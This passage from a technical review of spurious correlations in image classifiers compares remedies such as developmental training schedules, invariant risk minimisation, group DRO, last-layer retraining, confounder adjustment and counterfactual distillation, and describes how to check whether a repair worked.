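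The training schedule of Lu and colleagues might seem to support the original claim, because it increases both shape bias and robustness. This is the "developmental diet", in which the pictures become clearer as a simulated child grows up. Each pixel's colour is

(1 − S) × grey + S × full colour,

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. To imitate an infant's weak sensitivity to contrast, the software splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns and deletes those below a threshold, which falls with age. In the balanced version of the schedule, one pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life.

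That version raised shape bias from 34% to 83% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, the network was about twice as accurate as a conventionally trained one. Against one standard adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39% instead of 11%. Shuffling the simulated ages produced a lower shape bias, so the order of the pictures matters too.

But the schedule also shows the network many degraded pictures, and blur appears in both the training and the tests. The contrast schedule contributed most to both shape bias and robustness, so it could have caused both without either causing the other. Lu and colleagues did not include a control like the edge maps, which change shape bias without the same variety of appearance.

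The evidence now favours a narrower claim than the original, which is that varying the surface appearance of natural pictures makes networks more robust and often raises their shape bias as well. A developer who wants a classifier that works in snow should therefore measure its accuracy in snow rather than its shape bias.

### Lost cues, new artefacts and cues left alone

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes these edits as interventions that change an image's "style" but not its "content". Someone has to decide which features count as style, and treating a valid cue as style removes it from the training images. For example, repainting removes a zebra's stripes, and swapping backgrounds removes the leaf litter that helps identify a mushroom. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a method for outlining organs that alters the contrast and noise of scans,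 on the assumption that appearance is not causal. That assumption is reasonable for outlining the same organ on different scanners, but similar edits to photographs of skin could erase the uneven colour that dermatologists look for.

Generators introduce new faults. When Sauer and Geiger's system produces the texture of a small bird high in the air, the result still contains large areas of sky, so the texture carries background information. Some of the backgrounds it generates contain remnants of the object, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger consider this harmless because another object will cover the snout, but the new object has to be large enough to do so.

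If generated pictures look different from real ones, a network can also learn a separate rule for each kind. It could use texture in real pictures, where texture still predicts the label, and shape in generated ones. This might explain a result that surprised Bagad and colleagues. On the textured digits, a classifier trained only on recombined pictures was 81.4% accurate, but adding the original pictures reduced this to 62.8%. On the simplest coloured digits, however, adding the originals helped slightly.

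Poor masks cause a similar problem for AutoBackSwap. Masks that were too large did little harm, but masks that missed parts of the bird sharply reduced worst-group accuracy. The missed parts probably stayed in the backgrounds, which were paired with random labels, so the network learned to ignore those parts. With CFKD, a weak generator can make the repair useless or harmful. On the tissue slides, when an older explainer called DiME replaced SCE, the repair lowered the classifier's score from 55.3% to 48.4%.

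Even a clean edit breaks the correlation only for the cues it varies. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures had a background gap of 9.4 points, compared with 7.3 after standard training, because each repainted cow still stands in a repainted pasture. Lu and colleagues tested a network trained on repainted pictures on scenes whose parts form the outline of a hidden object. It named the object in only 14% of the scenes, compared with 9% for a standard network and 36% for one trained on the strongest infant schedule. The internal representations of the network trained on repainted pictures still grouped the test images by scene.

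Ilse and colleagues propose a test for choosing edits when the training pictures come from several known places. For each edit on a list, such as changes in hue, brightness or rotation, they train a network to predict where an edited picture came from. They keep the edit that makes this hardest, because it destroys the most information about the place. The test can only be used to compare edits already on the list. It also doesn't measure what happens to the object, so turning every picture black would be chosen if it were on the list.

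## Training objectives that look for stable cues

Developers can also change the training objective instead of the pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the pictures, so it favours whichever cue best predicts the label in that collection. Alternative objectives need extra information, such as where each picture came from or which cues it contains.

### The same rule in every environment

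An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and grass varies in strength and so may vanish elsewhere. Pooling them hides this variation.

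The idea comes from structural causal models. If the environments differ only through interventions that leave the mechanism producing Y intact, the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments. With both variables, the best prediction is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. Including X₂ makes the prediction more accurate, but the weights differ between environments, and the prediction fails if someone sets X₂ directly.

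Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective. It divides the classifier into a part Φ that extracts features from the picture and a final part w that turns the features into a prediction. Training minimises

R¹(w∘Φ) + R²(w∘Φ) + …,

where Rᵉ is the average loss (a measure of error) in environment e, on the condition that w is the best possible final part for Φ in every environment separately. If retraining w on one country's pictures alone would improve it there, Φ contains something unstable.

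This condition is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. It multiplies the network's outputs by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

sum over environments of Rᵉ + λ × (slope of Rᵉ with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The slope is zero if making the outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

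### Coloured handwritten digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the objective on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they built as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but use the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

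| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in both training environments, but a red digit has the label 1 about 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so no single w is best for colour in both. Shape passes the test because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment.

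| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a network given no colour information, without any indication that colour was the unreliable cue. Training did require each picture to be labelled with its environment. Splitting the collection randomly in half would not have worked, because colour would have been equally reliable in both halves.

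The example also suits the method because the digit determines the label. When the class instead determines the picture, even a valid cue can seem unstable. For example, when the shape rule outputs "cow", it is correct less often where cows are rare. IRM could penalise the outline for that difference unless the developer first made each class equally common across environments.

### How many environments are enough?

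Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to it varies. If each picture is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only invariant features only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower error.

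Suppose green ground indicates a cow with a strength of 3 in one country and 1 in another, while a grey sky does so with strengths of 1 and 3. Each cue is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries, so the training objective doesn't penalise a classifier for using it. The classifier would then be badly wrong in a new country where both strengths are −2. Training pictures from a third country would usually reveal that the sum is unstable, but real scenes have many more than two features, so they may require pictures from more countries.

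Photographs are not linear mixtures, and for the nonlinear case Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor ignores the environmental features on nearly all training pictures but uses them in any environment that differs enough from the training ones. Its penalty is almost zero, yet it does worse than guessing if the correlation is reversed in the new environment. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a predictor.

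Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers who proposed IRM, compared nine training methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding back one environment for testing. When they chose each method's settings using held-out pictures from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On the wildlife-camera pictures, ordinary training scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%.

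The method for choosing settings such as λ mattered more than the training method. The table shows accuracy on Coloured MNIST, averaged over the three environments, each used in turn for testing.

| Pictures used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
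| Pictures from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers chose the settings using labelled pictures from the test environment. A developer who had such pictures could also train on them.

The overall averages are weaker evidence against IRM than they seem, because six of the seven datasets don't directly test whether a method can ignore a cue whose relation to the label reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Coloured MNIST is the only dataset in which the environment changes how pictures relate to labels. In the other six, it mainly changes how the pictures look, for example from photographs to cartoons.

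### Training for the worst group

In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, a classifier can reach high average accuracy on the training set by using only the scene. The bird matches the scene in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, so such a classifier would be right on 95% of them. But it would be wrong on every water bird on land and every land bird on water, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

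*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses these four combinations of bird and scene as groups. Its method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method trains on all the groups at each step but gives more weight to those with higher losses so far. It can also add C/√n to a group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group. With C = 3, this adds 0.1 for a group of 900 pictures and 0.6 for a group of 25. A large network could still reduce the loss by memorising the rare pictures, so the method needs strong regularisation (limits on how closely the network can fit the training data), and training may need to stop early.

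Group DRO's success depends heavily on the choice of groups. If the groups on Coloured MNIST are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst accuracy is 80% and the digit rule's is 75%, so training for the worst group still favours colour. If the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule scores 0% in two of them and the digit rule scores 75% in all four. Group DRO therefore usually needs someone to name the misleading cue and record its value for every training and validation picture. With correct group labels, it reportedly significantly improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

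*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which needs group labels for far fewer pictures than group DRO. The method assumes that a network with ordinary training has already learned the valid features but gives too much weight to the misleading ones. The developer retrains only the last layer, which turns features into label scores, on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set gave results similar to those of group DRO. The balanced set should preferably contain pictures that the network was not trained on.

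Retraining the last layer cannot separate cues that earlier layers have mixed together. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where only the photograph determines the label. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph's share of the total effect is

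effect of replacing the photograph / (effect of replacing the photograph + effect of replacing the digit).

| Training | Photograph's share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, digit unrelated to the label | 95.6% |
| Ordinary, digit correlated with the label | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Last layer and new attention module trained | 95.2% |

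Many CNNs average each feature over all positions in the picture before the last layer. The same feature often responded to the digit in one place and the photograph in another, so the last layer could only keep or discard both. The attention module replaces the plain average with a weighted one, so the network can ignore the digit's positions. This would probably help less with fur colour and outline, which occupy the same part of the picture.

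### Equal outputs overall, or within each class?

Some methods penalise any statistical link between the classifier's output and the misleading cue. Outputs should be compared within each class. Among cows, the shape rule outputs "cow" 85% of the time on either background. Across all pictures of cows and camels, it outputs "cow" more often on grass than on sand, but only because most of the cows are on grass. Requiring the same outputs on both backgrounds across all pictures would therefore penalise the shape rule.

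When the picture causes the label, the right comparison can be the opposite one. Suppose two clinics photograph moles with severities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally common at both. Clinic A puts a ruler in every picture. Its dermatologists label a mole "suspicious" from severity 2, and those at clinic B from severity 3. A classifier that outputs the severity ignores the ruler, with these results:

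| Average output | Clinic A (ruler) | Clinic B (no ruler) |
|---|---|---|
| All moles | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Moles labelled "suspicious" | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Here the classifier's output is unrelated to the ruler across all moles, but related to it among the suspicious ones. Within each label, a penalty on differences in output between images with and without a ruler would push the classifier to use the ruler or to ignore some of the information about severity.

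Both classifiers are counterfactually invariant (changing the background or the ruler would not change their output), but they need different penalties because the causal graphs differ. Veitch and colleagues warn that a method built for one causal structure may do badly on another. Even the right penalty may make a classifier only partly invariant, so developers who can edit the cue should still test its effect directly.

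### Adjusting for a confounder inside the network

In causal inference, researchers adjust for a confounder by comparing cases that share the same value of it. For a feature x and a confounder C, the adjusted probability of a label is

sum over c of P(label | x, C = c) × P(C = c).

Suppose a collection has 100 pictures with grass, 90 of which show cows, and 100 with sand, 10 of which show cows. Brown coats appear on 80% of the animals on grass and 20% of those on sand, whatever the species. Of the 100 brown animals, 74 are cows. After adjusting for the background, the probability that an animal is a cow is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 50%, whether or not its coat is brown, so the correlation between brown coats and cows came entirely from the background.

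The formula gives the causal effect only if C is measured and covers all the common causes. Neural networks usually receive only pixels and labels, so methods differ in where they get C.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to name the confounders and record their values. The network divides its features into one part for the main task and one for each confounder. Training rewards each part for predicting its own target and penalises the mutual information (how much one part reveals about another) between the main part and the others.

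In one experiment, networks classified brain scans as coming from younger or older people. Sex and the source of the scan each matched the age group in 90% of the training scans.

| Method | Same correlations as in training | Reversed correlations | No correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without the penalty | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalanced training set | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

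MIMM-X was the most consistent, but resampling the training scans to balance sex and source gave better results when the correlations were absent. Resampling more than tripled the size of the training set, which is the main practical argument for MIMM-X. The MIMM-X penalty may conflict with its task, because age group and sex were correlated in the training scans, so two parts that each predicted their target well would have to be correlated too.

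Wu and colleagues criticised other methods for treating the background as the confounder by default, and had their network learn the confounders instead. The network clusters each class's features to separate causal factors from confounders linked to easily confused classes. It uses front-door adjustment to combine the causal factors with features from patches of the image. This technique does not require measuring the confounder, because it uses an intermediate variable that carries the cause's whole effect. The network also removes the learned confounders' influence from the features of the surroundings. On two datasets, the method outperformed earlier causal methods and methods guided by text.

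Without further evidence, better accuracy does not show that the part of the network's features called the "confounder" is the actual confounder. Clustering can find features that reliably accompany a class, but in the cow and camel collection, pasture accompanies 47 of the 50 cows and could look as reliable as the outline. A causal quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data look the same whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, so the data alone do not identify the direction.

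An auditor could test the names "causal" and "confounder" by changing the background in a picture and checking whether only the "confounder" features change. Fay and colleagues ran a related check by trying to predict a person's sex from the features meant for age. Accuracy was 70.3% without the penalty and 51.8% with MIMM-X, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the network separated the confounders it was given, but not that it would separate others.

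### Five repairs on very small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs using few pictures and a very strong misleading correlation, conditions that are common in medicine. They used the same five tasks as the earlier tests of counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method in which a teacher judges generated changes to the training pictures. For each task except the follicle task, they made two training sets. In the symmetric set, the misleading cue matched the label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the asymmetric set, the cue was evenly split in one class and had the same value in 98% of the other.

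Each of these sets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, so a rare group had eight pictures for training and two for validation. The follicle data kept their natural proportions and had 1,507 pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each set in the ordinary way and applied every repair to the same biased network.

The study that tested CFKD, group DRO and last-layer retraining also tested two forms of class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both use pictures with and without a misleading cue to find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then sets the activity along that direction to its average for pictures without the cue. For example, if the activity is (4, 3), the cue lies along the first axis and the average there is 1, the result is (1, 3). Right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead retrains the network with a penalty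 on how strongly its output responds to changes along that direction. Both methods can impair the network's use of a valid cue if its direction overlaps with that of the misleading cue.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Task | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
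| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
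| Cancer cells, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Cancer cells, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. On the asymmetric cancer data, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the reason, partly because judging the generated tissue images takes expert knowledge. CFKD also required the most computation.

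CFKD's lead is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2025 paper that tested CFKD on these tasks, and five of the CFKD scores are identical to those in that paper, so this is not an independent replication. The teacher was again a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, an advantage the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had only 32 balanced pictures in every task except the follicle one. These came from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. The study compares the methods when rare pictures are extremely scarce, and the ranking could change if there were hundreds of them.

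### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. These labels were almost perfect for the squares, where the misleading cue was the brightness of the background. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond hair task, SpRAy produced no usable labels. On the symmetric smile data, it assigned 30 pictures to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there.

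Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps and drew the clusters by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. An auditor who didn't know the cue might not find the same clusters. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smile data. On the follicle data it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the accuracy of the unrepaired model.

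Even with correct labels, developers still had to choose among versions of a repaired network. If a rare group has two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture changes the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points. A version that guesses at random on the rare pictures has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries many settings will probably find some that look good by luck.

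This most affected the methods with many settings. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond hair data, removing the cue's direction in an early layer gave the highest validation accuracy, but removing it in a middle layer gave the highest test accuracy. On the follicles, the researchers chose a version that scored 76.6% on the test set, although estimating the direction another way would have given 81.1%. If a rare group is missing from the validation data, researchers cannot measure accuracy on it and could still choose a network that fails on it completely.

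Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't need group labels and can generate images for groups that have none. Its choice among versions of the model depends on the teacher and the generator rather than on a few rare images.

### Checking a repair

The auditor can first repeat the interventions that revealed the shortcut, using new pictures. If swapping the background changed the prediction before the repair, the auditor can measure how much the swap still changes it. The size of the effect is more informative than whether the label changes. In Chew and Wang's experiment, for example, the digit still accounted for about 18% of the total effect after last-layer retraining. It also helps to edit the cue in a different way from the repair, because a network can learn to ignore one kind of edit and still respond to the cue itself.

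The second check is to test the network where the old correlation no longer holds. Fay and colleagues use three test sets, in which the correlations are the same as in training, reversed or absent. A large drop in performance from the first to the second indicates that the network still uses the shortcut. But a small drop doesn't show that a repair worked. One version of MIMM-X, without two components that balance its training, scored similarly on all three sets (46.3%, 54.0% and 53.5%) because it had learned almost nothing about age.

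Reversing a known correlation tests only the cues that someone has identified, so the auditor also needs images from a hospital, camera site or country not used in the training or the repair. Good accuracy on these images is encouraging, but the same shortcut may work on them too, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about a patient's sex on chest X-rays.

The last check is to search the repaired network for a second shortcut. The predecessor of MIMM-X could remove only one confounder at a time, so on the brain scans, where both sex and source were misleading, the network could still use the other one. It scored 45.7% when the correlations were reversed, which is worse than guessing.

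A dataset may also contain a second shortcut that nobody planned. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for differences between hospitals in the cancer data, it grouped some pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image. In the symmetric training set, the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. Removing the hospitals' colour differences would have left the bar as a cue for "healthy".
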